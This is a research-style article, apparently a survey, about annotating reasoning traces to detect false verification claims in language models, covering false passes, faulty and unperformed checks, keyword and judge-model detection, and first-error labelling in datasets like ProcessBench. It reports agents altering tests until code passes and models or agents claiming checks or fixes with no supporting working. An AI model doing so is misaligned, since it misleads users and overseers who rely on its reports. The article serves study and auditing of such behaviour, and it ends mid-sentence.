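# Step-level error annotation for detecting false verification claims in reasoning traces

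## What a false check is and how one is established

Many language models write out their working before they answer a question, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes the query, which is everything the model receives, from the trace and the answer at its end. To judge a trace piece by piece, annotators cut it into steps, the units that receive labels. A step is usually a line, a paragraph or a group of paragraphs. Crude rules, such as cutting at every blank line, are often good enough, but models format their text differently, so one model's step may hold much more than another's.

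In long reasoning traces, models go back over results they have already reached. A passage that tests, or purports to test, such a result is a check, and its conclusion that the result is right or wrong is its verdict. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) prints a trace in which a model counts the numbers up to 2003 that are not divisible by 3, 23, 29 or 2003. The model goes over its sums line by line, writes "Correct" after each, arrives at 1233 and then writes, "Wait, but let me check if that answer makes sense." Checks vary in how much they contain. Some lines of that trace show arithmetic before the word "Correct" (69 × 29 = 2001, so 69 fits into 2003 twenty-nine times), while one has little more than "same, 0."

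A false check is a verification claim whose verdict is wrong, whose working is wrong, or which has no working at all. Readers who see "verified" in a trace will probably trust the answer more, and a false check does not justify that trust. Calling a check false does not imply an intent to deceive.

### Verdict against truth

Two facts about a check are enough to sort most cases: whether the result was in truth right, and which verdict the check reached.

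| | Verdict: the result is right | Verdict: the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The result is right** | Correct pass | False alarm |
| **The result is wrong** | False pass | Detected error |

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same table for terminal agents, which are models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. It calls the false pass a "missed error" and adds a column for checks that end without a usable verdict, for instance because a test timed out. In one annotated example of a detected error, the agent has to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The agent writes a full but incorrect proof and runs Coq on the file. Coq rejects line 13. The agent repairs that part of the proof and runs Coq again, and the file compiles.

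The table does not record how a check reached its verdict, so it misses two kinds of failure. A faulty check has an error in its own working, whether or not its verdict is correct. An unperformed check is a statement that something was checked, with no working in the trace, or no action in the log, to support it. Either label can apply in addition to a cell of the table. For example, a check can be both a false pass and faulty.

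### One problem, five checks

A shop orders 17 boxes of 24 pens and returns 3 of the boxes. How many pens does it keep? It keeps 14 boxes, which hold 14 × 24 = 336 pens. Here are five ways a model might answer and then check its answer.

| Case | Answer | Text that serves as the check | Verdict against truth | Working | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 326 | "I checked this" | Passes a wrong result | None | False pass and unperformed check |
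| B | 326 | 240 + 86 = 326, with 4 × 24 taken as 86 | Passes a wrong result | Contains an error | False pass and faulty check |
| C | 408, from 17 × 24 | 340 + 68 = 408 | Passes a wrong result | True arithmetic on the wrong quantity | False pass |
| D | 336 | 408 − 72 = 336 (all the pens, less those in 3 boxes) | Passes a right result | Sound | Correct pass, no false check |
| E | 336 | 336 / 24 = 15 | Passes a right result | Contains an error | Faulty check |

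In case B, the model splits 14 × 24 into 10 × 24 and 4 × 24. It gets the first product right, 240, but writes 86 for the second, which should be 96. The last line, 240 + 86 = 326, is true, so an auditor (here and later, any human or machine that labels checks) that tests only that line finds no error. The check agrees with the answer because it contains the same slip that would produce the answer.

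Case C is harder to catch because its arithmetic is correct. 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408. But 408 is the number of pens the shop ordered, not the number it keeps. Lee and Hockenmaier call a step grounded if it is true to the query, and valid if it contains no error of inference or calculation. The arithmetic in case C is therefore valid, but the claim that the shop keeps 408 pens is ungrounded. It seems more useful to keep "faulty" for errors inside the working, because rechecking every product with a calculator will expose the error in B but never the one in C. One could still argue that picking the wrong quantity is an error in the working, and that C should count as faulty too.

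In case E, the verdict is correct but the check is still bad. The check gives 336 / 24 as 15, when it is 14. A quotient of 15 would have counted against the answer, because the shop kept 14 boxes. Scoring verdicts alone puts E in the same cell as D. The accuracy measure in *LUMOS* (2026), for example, is the share of a model's judgements on proposed answers that match the truth, so D and E both earn full marks. *When Verification Fails* (2026) separates them by having GPT-4o-mini check its own answers to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, then having a stronger model judge the verdict and the soundness of the reasoning separately.

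None of the five is a false alarm. A false alarm would occur if the model reached 336, rechecked its work, miscalculated 4 × 24 as 86, and concluded that 336 was wrong. That check would also be faulty, and if the model acted on it, it would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs up to four things to call a check false: the result being checked, the verdict, the working, and a ground truth that does not depend on the trace.

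The verdict in case C depends on which result the check tests. The same wording is a correct pass if it tests the claim "17 × 24 = 408" but a false pass if it tests "the shop keeps 408 pens". With agents, the difficulty is timing, because the work under test keeps changing. Luo and colleagues therefore identify the exact command after which a complete solution first exists, and they judge that version, even if the agent later changed it.

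A verdict is often explicit ("so that's right"), but a model may also write 336 / 24 = 15 and continue without stating one. An auditor then has to infer from the unchanged answer that the model treated the check as passed. If a model writes "let me check" and then changes the subject, there may be no verdict to assess.

Case A raises the question of what the absence of working proves. This is easier to answer for agents, because researchers can consult a log of their actions. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 runs in which coding agents submitted programs that failed an independent evaluation. It has labels for six kinds of deficient testing and a separate label for runs with no observable verification. The judge models that assign these labels are instructed to distinguish tests that an agent planned from tests that it executed. Several of the six kinds resemble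 case C. For example, an agent may run a real test that covers too little, or alter the test until the program passes, so the log records a check that took place but proved nothing.

A check that is missing from the log may still have happened. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) compares ten announcements by agents that they had fixed something with the dates on the files concerned. For three of the ten, nobody had modified the file after the announcement. Either the agent never made the fix or it made the fix earlier and announced it late, and the date alone is not enough to tell which. Ten claims are very few, and they concern repairs rather than checks, but case A is ambiguous in the same way. A model might in principle have recomputed 14 × 24 in its internal calculations without writing any of it down. "Unperformed" therefore means only that nothing in the record supports the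 claim.

The truth still has to be established, and it may come from a known answer, a calculator, a proof checker or a task's official tests. Asking the same model to solve the problem again is a poor substitute. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models that process both images and text a set of questions about medical images and collected the wrong answers. When each model solved those questions again without seeing its earlier answer, it made the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. The models judged answers about images, and did so in a separate prompt, so the figure does not carry over to checks inside a written trace. The same risk still applies there, because two calculations may agree only because they share a mistake, as in case B.

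Not every case requires all four items. The true answer, 336, is enough to show that A, B and C are false passes, but the auditor needs the working to tell them apart. The check in E appears sound when judged by the true answer alone, and only the working shows that it is false. D takes the most work, because the auditor must examine all four items to establish that a check is not false in any respect.

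### Validity and faithfulness

Whether the written text is sound is a separate question from whether it has anything to do with how the model got its answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a trace valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They call it faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on.

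To measure validity, Nwadike and colleagues propose a step validity rate, which is the share of steps in a trace that pass some verifier, averaged over all traces. A stricter measure, the verified solution rate, is the share of traces in which every step passes. Suppose the verifier is a calculator, and the trace in case E consists of 17 − 3 = 14, 14 × 24 = 336 and 336 / 24 = 15. Two of the three steps pass, so the trace has a step validity of 0.67 and does not count toward the verified solution rate, although its answer is right. The trace in case C consists of 17 × 24 = 408 and 340 + 68 = 408. Both steps pass, so the trace gets a perfect score on both measures, although its final answer is wrong. A calculator checks only the local correctness of steps, which is the first half of the definition.

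Whether a check is faithful is a separate question from whether it is correct. The check in case D is valid, but the model's answer may already have been fixed at 336 before it wrote the check, in which case the check is true but had no effect on the answer. Case B may well be faithful, because if the model really did compute 4 × 24 as 86, the text accurately records a bad calculation. Researchers test faithfulness by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls verification steps "decorative" when altering them hardly changes the answer.

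Lee and Hockenmaier point out that "faithfulness" most commonly means consistency with the query and the earlier steps, which is the same as groundedness and validity. Even when it means "reflects what produced the answer", it is not a single quantity, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave diverging results on the same data. The definition of a false check does not depend on any of these meanings or measures. An auditor can establish all four kinds (false pass, false alarm, faulty check, unperformed check) from the trace, the log and an independent truth, without a theory of what happened inside the model.

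### A rate of what?

A rate of false checks means little unless the auditor states its denominator. In the five cases above, three checks were false passes. That is three of five checks, and also three of five passes, because all five checks ended in a pass. As a share of wrong results, however, it is three of three, because every wrong result passed its check.

The gap can be much wider with larger numbers. For example, a check might pass half of wrong results and 95% of right ones. It is run on 1,000 results from a strong solver, which gets 800 right, and on 1,000 from a weak solver, which gets 200 right.

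| False passes as a share of | Strong solver (100 false passes) | Weak solver (400 false passes) |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 10% (of 1,000) | 40% (of 1,000) |
| All passes | 12% (of 860) | 68% (of 590) |
| All wrong results that were checked | 50% (of 200) | 50% (of 800) |

The check is equally good in both columns, but only the bottom row shows this. The right measure for comparing two models' checking ability is therefore false passes as a share of wrong results. A user who sees a pass without knowing the truth wants to know how far to trust it. For them, the relevant figure is false passes as a share of all passes, which depends heavily on how often the solver is right to begin with. An auditor can use false passes as a share of all checks to estimate how many to expect in a set of traces.

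Published figures use different rows of this table. Jin and colleagues report that their models accepted 71.0% of incorrect answers. Luo and colleagues report both of the more informative rates. Their agents' checks exposed 61.43% of wrong solutions, but only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were right.

Studying faulty and unperformed checks requires a sample that includes right results as well as wrong ones, because these checks occur with both. A sample of only wrong results would exclude case E. For the same reason, the 249 failed runs in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* can show which kinds of bad testing accompany failure, but not how common bad testing is among all runs.

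Even the total number of checks depends on how a study defines a check and which checks it includes. Luo and colleagues count a check only if the agent actively obtained outside evidence about its solution, so a bare declaration does not qualify. That rule excludes case A and lowers the share of false passes from three in five to two in four. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds 19.1 checks per trace in the middle of the reasoning and 6.1 of the final answer, so a study restricted to final answers covers about a quarter of the checks.

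Long and colleagues divide checks into corrective ones, which find an error and repair it, and confirmatory ones, which leave the earlier result as it was. The share of confirmatory checks is not a rate of false checks, because their instructions to the annotating model put "confirming a correct result" and "reaffirming a wrong result" under a single label. Cases B, C, D and E would all receive that label. A high share of confirmatory checks may mean that the reasoning model was mostly right, or that it repeatedly reaffirmed its own mistakes. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether each result was correct.

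## Finding the checks in a reasoning trace

Reasoning traces are long, and nothing in them marks where a check begins. In tests by Long and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote about 11,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) per mathematics problem. Before auditors can judge any check, they have to divide the trace into steps, find the steps that test something, and decide where each check starts and stops. The way they make these choices changes the counts.

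### Cutting the trace into steps

Most researchers split traces into steps at blank lines. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives two reasons for doing so: models tend to reason in paragraphs, and newline-separated steps worked for the human annotators of PRM800K, a large set of mathematics solutions with a label on every step. It also notes that few studies have tested the choice directly.

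The trouble is that a blank line is a matter of layout. *StepWiser* (2025) objects that such rules often put an explanation in one chunk and its equation in the next. Checks suffer from this in particular. Suppose a model has worked out that 14 boxes of 24 pens hold 336 pens, and then writes:

> Let me check this.
>
> 14 × 20 = 280 and 14 × 4 = 56.
>
> 280 + 56 = 336, so that's right.

Splitting at blank lines gives three steps: an announcement, some working and a verdict. Someone who sees only the first step cannot tell whether a check followed, and the second step on its own is just arithmetic. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) splits only where the blank line follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This makes the rule more robust for code and long algebraic derivations, but it would still split this example into three steps.

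*Reasoning Jury* rejects the alternative of having a language model divide the trace by meaning, because the boundaries change from one run to the next and the model may alter the text as it copies it. The second problem seems worse for an audit of checks, since a segmenter that tidies the text is likely to drop the repeated calculations the auditor wants. The segmentation prompt in *SCOPE-RL* (2026) tries to prevent this by telling the segmenter to keep repetitions, sanity checks and hesitations, not to merge similar steps, and not to judge whether a step is correct. But its output format asks for "what the model is doing in this exact moment", which may lead the segmenter to describe the text rather than copy it. If the segments are meant to be copies, an auditor can at least join them and compare the result with the original.

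*StepWiser* fine-tunes the reasoning model on well-segmented traces so that it marks its own steps as it writes. This produces fewer and more complete steps, but it does not help with traces that another model has already written. DeltaBench, a benchmark of annotated traces, uses longer sections as its units. With a coarse enough unit, the pen check above is one step instead of three, so any measured share of steps that check something depends on how the trace is split.

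### Searching for words

The easiest way to find checks is to search for the phrases that tend to open them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compiled fifteen such phrases in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, including "recheck", "double-check", "verify again" and "go over the steps". They left out "wait" and "try again" because these produced too many false hits. They ran the list over 40,000 responses to 500 mathematics questions and found that the phrases varied by model family. "Re-evaluate" and "verify again" were common in Qwen2.5 models and absent from DeepSeek models, while Llama models used "think again" more often. A list that suits one family will therefore undercount checks in another.

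Even this selective list produces false matches. In one response, the model explains a search procedure that has the reader raise *k* and "check again" until an equation holds. The phrase matches, but the model is not rechecking anything it has already stated.

Words that signal a verdict need to be treated separately from words that signal the start of a check. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) studies models that judge solutions paragraph by paragraph, and it uses keywords to confirm that a paragraph accepts a step. The paragraph must contain "correct", "okay" or "no error", and it must not contain "incorrect", "not correct", "let me" or "let's". The last two are excluded because a sentence like "let me check if this is correct" contains "correct" but signals only that a check is starting.

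### What "wait" indicates

Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before DeepSeek trained it into DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and receives a reward for the right ones. Reports on R1-Zero drew attention to words like "wait", which became more frequent during that training, and many readers took the increase as a sign that the model had learned to check itself. One of the base model's answers, about Pascal's triangle, contains the stage direction "\*awkward silence\*" followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking", which looks more like an imitation of something on the web than like a check.

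*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026), the most detailed history of the word "wait", counts its use at successive stages of training in many open models. Eighteen of the paper's runs applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model (one trained mainly to continue text) that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

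The word "wait" comes from training data. In OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate versions, it occurs at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to about 12.7. This evidence is observational, so it shows at which stage of training the word became common, but not which documents caused it.

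Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait" in Qwen2.5 base models, but Liu and colleagues found "double-check" and "check again" most often in that same family. Two auditors using different keyword lists could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether these models check their work. The choice of keyword matters even more for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, where 98.3 of every 1,000 sentences open with "but" and only 0.2 open with "wait". Counts also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. When Kou and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.6, the rate of "wait" in the final OLMo-3 model rose from 12.4 to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens.

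Kou and colleagues tested whether the word "wait" signals an error. They prepared correct partial solutions and copies with one arithmetic error inserted, let the model continue each, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. For OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning, it appeared after 73.7% of the partial solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without. For the base model, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%. The word is therefore evidence of an error, and stronger evidence after training than before. But errors are usually rarer than correct steps. If one step in twenty were wrong, the rates after training would imply that only about 13% of the "waits" followed an error.

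The word "wait" doesn't reliably open a check either. A panel of annotators judged 15 of 27 uses from OLMo-3 after mid-training to be reflective, compared with two of 27 from pretraining. These samples are small, but the results are consistent with the decision by Liu and colleagues to leave the word out.

Responses that contain such phrases are not reliably better either. In *EDGE-GRPO*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) flagged responses by keyword and found that, for most models, the flagged ones were less accurate than the model's responses overall. The exceptions were two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. This comparison doesn't account for question difficulty, and models may reflect more on questions they find hard. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing responses to the same question. They sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero to each question that had drawn some reflection,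 and on nearly half of the questions the reflective responses were no more accurate than the rest. This is evidence that reflection doesn't reliably improve accuracy, but it is far from showing that reflection reduces it.

Adding words of hesitation to a model's output does little to correct its errors. Zhang and colleagues appended "Wait!", "Hmm" or a similar prompt to wrong answers and let the models continue. Most models then got fewer than 5% of these questions right.

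### Classifying with a judge model

A judge model can recognise a check from what a passage does, whatever its wording. *Thought Anchors* (2025), for example, uses a language model to sort every sentence of a trace into one of eight categories by function. The "self checking" category covers verifying earlier steps, while a separate category, "uncertainty management", covers confusion, re-evaluation and backtracking. An auditor who collects only "self checking" sentences could miss the moments when a check finds an error, because a model that has just found one tends to backtrack.

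Judges also produce false positives. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for reflection in responses, including reflection without any keyword. In one response, the model searched for the largest number below 500 that is a multiple of both 3 and 4. It tried 496, rejected it because it is not divisible by 3, and moved on to 492. GPT-4o-mini labeled this ordinary search as self-reflection. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the judge with keyword matching so that each could filter out the other's false positives. However, the combination may again miss checks without a keyword, which the judge was added to catch.

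Long and colleagues also use a judge, with stricter written rules for what counts as the start of a check. The table shows the results of three detectors on six sentences. The first five are examples from the papers above, and the last comes from the pen problem, where the model has already stated that the shop keeps 336 pens.

| Sentence | Search for "wait" | Keyword list of Liu and colleagues | Rules of Long and colleagues | Does it start a check? |
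|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, 2 is 2/1." | Hit | No hit | No hit | No, it restates a value |
| "increase k and check again" | No hit | Hit | No hit | No, it describes a search |
| "Let me think again." | No hit | Hit | No hit | Not by itself |
| "Wait, let me compute this again carefully." | Hit | No hit | Hit | Yes |
| "Let me plug this back into the equation to see if it works." | No hit | No hit | Hit | Yes |
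| "408 − 72 = 336" | No hit | No hit | No hit | Yes, without announcing it |

The judge does better than either search here, partly because its instructions include some of these sentences as examples. But judges also make mistakes that no written rule predicts. In a small audit by Kou and colleagues, one judge's results showed revisions becoming rarer over training, while human labels showed them becoming more common.

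### Rethinking and rechecking

Long and colleagues applied this kind of classification to whole traces. The traces came from four open models (Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) on four mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (from a hard American school competition), the easier AMC 2023, and MATH500. They split the traces at line breaks and showed GPT-5 each step on its own. They told GPT-5 to label a step reflective only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning and monitors, evaluates or revises that reasoning. "This approach might be wrong" counts as reflective, but a calculation or an explanation of why a step works does not.

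GPT-5 then used the surrounding text to classify each reflective step as a rethink or a recheck. In a rethink, the reasoning model changes its strategy, for instance by dropping a plan or trying another method. In a recheck, it tests a result it has already stated. Rechecks are therefore the steps an audit of checks would examine, and GPT-5 further classified them as corrective or confirmatory.

Reflective steps often approached or exceeded a third of all steps. Their share was highest on MATH500 for every model, although its problems are easier than AIME's, so the share does not rise with difficulty. For Qwen3-8B, about 40–58% of reflective steps were rechecks, and about 85–95% of rechecks were confirmatory. If a third of all steps are reflective, about 13–19% of all steps are rechecks, and only about 1–3% are corrective.

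To test GPT-5's labels, Long and colleagues had a human expert label 1,000 reflective steps by the same scheme.

| Human label | GPT-5: corrective | GPT-5: confirmatory | GPT-5: rethink | GPT-5: unable to classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective (54) | 47 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Confirmatory (428) | 1 | 369 | 17 | 41 |
| Rethink (518) | 0 | 4 | 471 | 43 |

The two labelers agreed on 88.7% of steps. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81. In 89 of the 113 disagreements, GPT-5 declined to choose. In most of the remaining 24, one labeler marked a confirmatory recheck and the other marked a rethink. Only two were between a confirmatory recheck and a corrective one. The main proportion is the same under either set of labels, with 89% of rechecks confirmatory.

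The evaluation cannot measure how many checks GPT-5 missed. All 1,000 steps came from those GPT-5 had already labeled reflective, so the human expert never saw the checks it had missed.

The expert's 428 confirmatory steps could include many false passes or none, because the label doesn't record whether a check was right to confirm. False alarms can also end up under this label. GPT-5 was instructed to use the corrective label only for checks that replace a wrong result with a right one, so a check that replaces a right result with a wrong one is labeled confirmatory. GPT-5 also had to decide what was wrong from the trace alone, without a known answer.

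### Where a check begins and ends

In the second half of the same study, Long and colleagues wanted to interrupt a model when it started a check that was unlikely to find anything. They needed whole checks instead of single steps, so they built a pool of about 10,000 past checks. GPT-5 read complete traces and copied out each sentence that starts a recheck. The researchers then used a second prompt to test each sentence alone for a clear intention to verify. They cut a fixed-size window around each sentence that passed, and GPT-5 labelled the window "necessary" if the check led to a correction and "unnecessary" if nothing changed.

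They discarded the windows in which GPT-5 could not tell whether the check was necessary. A check that runs past the edge of its window has no visible outcome, so the pool probably underrepresents long checks. About 70% of the remaining checks were labelled unnecessary, well below the 85–95% from the analysis of steps. The two figures are not interchangeable, because the analyses used different problems and units, and this one excluded unclear cases. The labels also differ slightly. Here any changed value is treated as evidence of a correction, so a check that wrongly changes a right answer would probably count as "necessary", whereas under the earlier instructions it was "unsuccessful".

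Fixed windows also group separate verdicts together. In one stored example, another attempt at the problem of counting numbers up to 2003, the model stops in the middle of its last subtraction to verify each step again and writes "Correct" after three of its totals. Because the whole window has one label, an auditor could report one false check out of three or one out of one if one of those verdicts were wrong. For an audit, it seems better to end each check at the sentence that gives its verdict, record which result the verdict concerns, and mark the check as open if the trace moves on without a verdict.

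Long and colleagues trained a small classifier on the extracted sentences to detect checks while a model was still writing. Its accuracy was 97%, but the test labels came from GPT-5's own extraction and filtering, so the figure measures how well the classifier imitates GPT-5. Cutting off every recheck it detected lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model, while cutting off only those that resembled unnecessary checks in the pool changed it by less than one point in either direction. The selective method shortened traces by up to 16.8%; the abstract's figure of 20.3% comes from cutting off every recheck. The loss of accuracy from cutting them all suggests that some rechecks are useful, even though most change nothing.

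### What detection misses

Silent recomputation is the clearest gap. The last line of the table of sentences, 408 − 72 = 336, calculates the number of pens a second way, which checks the first result. It contains no keyword, and the strict rule for reflective steps excludes it because it is a calculation. To find such checks, an auditor has to follow candidate answers through the text and notice when the trace reaches the same quantity twice.

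Checks that spread over several steps cause a different error. If a model writes that it will test a formula on small cases and then works through five of them in separate paragraphs, GPT-5 may count only the first statement as reflective, because it is given each step without the others. The share of reflective steps then understates how much of the trace goes into checking. The share overstates it when a model writes "let me double-check" three times before doing a single check, since that adds three reflective steps.

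Some traces are not available. According to Anthropic's developer documentation as of July 2026, the thinking text its Claude models return is a summary, never the raw chain of thought. The complete reasoning comes with it only in encrypted form. Claude Mythos Preview omits even the summary unless developers ask for it, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*.

Most of the methods above don't work on a summary of a trace. Counting "wait" measures the summary's style, and the summary may reduce three rechecks to one clause or omit them. The label "unperformed check" also becomes unreliable. If a summary reads "I verified the total" and shows no working, the model may have claimed a check it never made, or the summary may have left the working out. Long and colleagues analyzed four open models, which researchers can run themselves to obtain the full text.

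## Human labels that stop at the first error

After an auditor finds a check, someone has to judge it and the steps around it. Researchers have paid people to label the steps of model-written solutions since at least 2022, mostly to train or test process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only its final answer. In most of the resulting datasets, annotators stop at the first mistake. This is a reasonable way to train a reward model, but it leaves false passes out of the data, because a false pass can only come after the mistake it fails to catch.

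### How annotators came to stop at the first error

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had annotators label a model's solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Each annotator saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A mistake was major if the step stated something incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the right answer without undoing it. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later steps counted as incorrect, although annotators did not judge the later steps individually.

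Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed a test that required finding the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. The researchers gave a fifth of the training problems to more than one annotator. They discarded the work of four people who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time, along with problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. This removed about 20% of the data and left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step in 92% of cases, with a Cohen's κ of 0.915. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used the same problems to decide which annotators to keep.

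Agreement was much worse on solutions that ended in the right answer. Annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether such a solution was free of mistakes, but κ was only 0.34, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. For one model, 7.9% of right answers came with a mistaken step if both annotators had to see a mistake, and 31.7% did if one was enough. In one solution, an annotator had marked a blank step before the final answer as a mistake.

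Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI did similar work on a far larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their dataset, PRM800K, holds 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Excluding quality-control items and steps that labelers could not finish leaves about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelers knew the right final answer but saw no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them toward one method.

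Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. According to the paper's summary of the instructions, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, a positive step also moves the solution forward, and any other step is negative. The main text instead describes neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones. The difference matters for checks because a correct check seldom moves a solution forward and is therefore probably neutral under the first definition.

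The PRM800K labels were collected in two phases. In the first, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labelers rated several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all of them were negative. The solution then continued from a positive alternative, or from a neutral one if none was positive, and often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelers stopped at the first negative step. This phase ran for ten rounds. In each round, the researchers selected the wrong-answer solutions that their current reward model rated most highly, had people label them, and retrained the reward model. Only 13.2% of second-phase solutions end in the right answer, compared with 85.1% in the first phase. To qualify for the second phase, labelers had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions,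 and the researchers later mixed more test questions into the labelers' ordinary work.

Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first error mainly for the sake of comparing reward models trained on step labels with reward models trained on final answers. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information. For a wrong one, a first-error label adds only the location of the first mistake. Labeling later steps would have given the step-trained models a further advantage and cost more.

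*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) applied the convention outside mathematics. Its dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, covers five tasks, including sorting words alphabetically and tracking shuffled objects. For four of the tasks, people labelled 300 traces each, 255 with wrong final answers and 45 with right ones. A program did most of the labelling for the fifth task, matching brackets. At least three annotators without special expertise checked each trace, stopping at the first wrong step, and settled disagreements by majority. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, was between 0.979 and 0.998. Tyen and colleagues chose tasks with unambiguous mistakes, so agreement is likely to be lower on harder material.

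In one trace, the model drops the word "hypochlorite" from a list at step 4 but includes it in the correct final list at step 5. Annotators still labeled step 4 as the mistake. Traces that contain a mistake but reach the right answer are common in some tasks. In logical deduction, 294 of the 300 traces contain a mistake, so at least 39 of the 45 traces with right answers contain one.

### ProcessBench and its score

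ProcessBench is probably the dataset that researchers now use most often to test error-finding. To build it, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took problems from four sources, had twelve open models solve them, and chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, passed an examination and worked with reference solutions. Three of them judged each solution. If they disagreed, others joined until three people gave the same label. If no three agreed after five people had judged a solution, the researchers discarded it, and they discarded about 30% of solutions this way. The discarded solutions are presumably the subtle ones, so the benchmark may be easier than the material it came from.

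| Source of the problems | Solutions | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | Erroneous solutions on which the first three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 400 | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 66.7% |
| MATH (competition) | 1,000 | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad) | 1,000 | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 1,000 | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 47.8% |

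A step is wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction or a misunderstood concept, or if it omits a condition or justification that the solution needs. Zheng and colleagues give a different reason for stopping at the first such step, which is that annotators could disagree about how to label later steps. For example, if a model calculates x = 2 when x is 3 and then does valid algebra with the 2, annotators could disagree about whether the algebra is correct, because it follows the rules but uses a wrong input.

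The benchmark asks a model to name the first wrong step or to say that there is none. Its score, F1, combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × A_wrong × A_right / (A_wrong + A_right)

Here A_wrong is the share of erroneous solutions in which the model identifies the first wrong step, and A_right is the share of error-free solutions that it classifies as error-free. A model that labels every solution error-free gets an A_right of 100% and an A_wrong of 0%, so its F1 is 0. If A_wrong is 40% and A_right is 90%, F1 is about 55%, lower than their average of 65%. This differs from the F1 in most machine-learning papers, which combines precision and recall. The model's judgments about steps after the first error do not affect the score.

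The convention is still in use. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, define the correct label for a solution as the position of its first wrong step, and also note that correctness may be ambiguous after that step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests its models on ProcessBench with the same F1. Annotation software also uses the convention. In the default mode described in Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the annotator clicks the first incorrect step and the program marks every earlier step correct.

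### The same label for a caught error and a missed one

Case B of the pen problem shows what is lost when labeling stops at the first error. In that case, the check repeats the mistake that led to the wrong answer. The table compares this trace, written out in four steps, with one in which the model makes the same mistake but catches it.

| Step | Case B | The same mistake, caught |
|---|---|---|
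| 1 | 17 − 3 = 14 boxes | 17 − 3 = 14 boxes |
| 2 | 14 × 24 = 326 | 14 × 24 = 326 |
| 3 | Check: 240 + 86 = 326, so that's right | Check: 240 + 96 = 336, so 326 is wrong |
| 4 | The shop keeps 326 pens | The shop keeps 336 pens |
| First-error label | Step 2 | Step 2 |

The check in step 3 is a false pass in the left column and catches the error in the right column, but a first-error label is the same for both traces. Annotators for PRM800K, BIG-Bench Mistake and ProcessBench would not have judged step 3 in either trace. The rules of Uesato and colleagues would have required the label "incorrect" for step 3 in both, because it comes after step 2.

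An annotator who stops at the first error will never label a false pass. A false pass is a check that declares a wrong result correct, so the trace must have stated that result before the check. The wrong result is either an error itself or follows from an earlier one, so the annotator stops before reaching the check.

The omission carries over into training. In the objective that Gadetsky and colleagues give for ordinary, supervised process reward models, the model learns to maximise the log-probability of the labelled position *j*:

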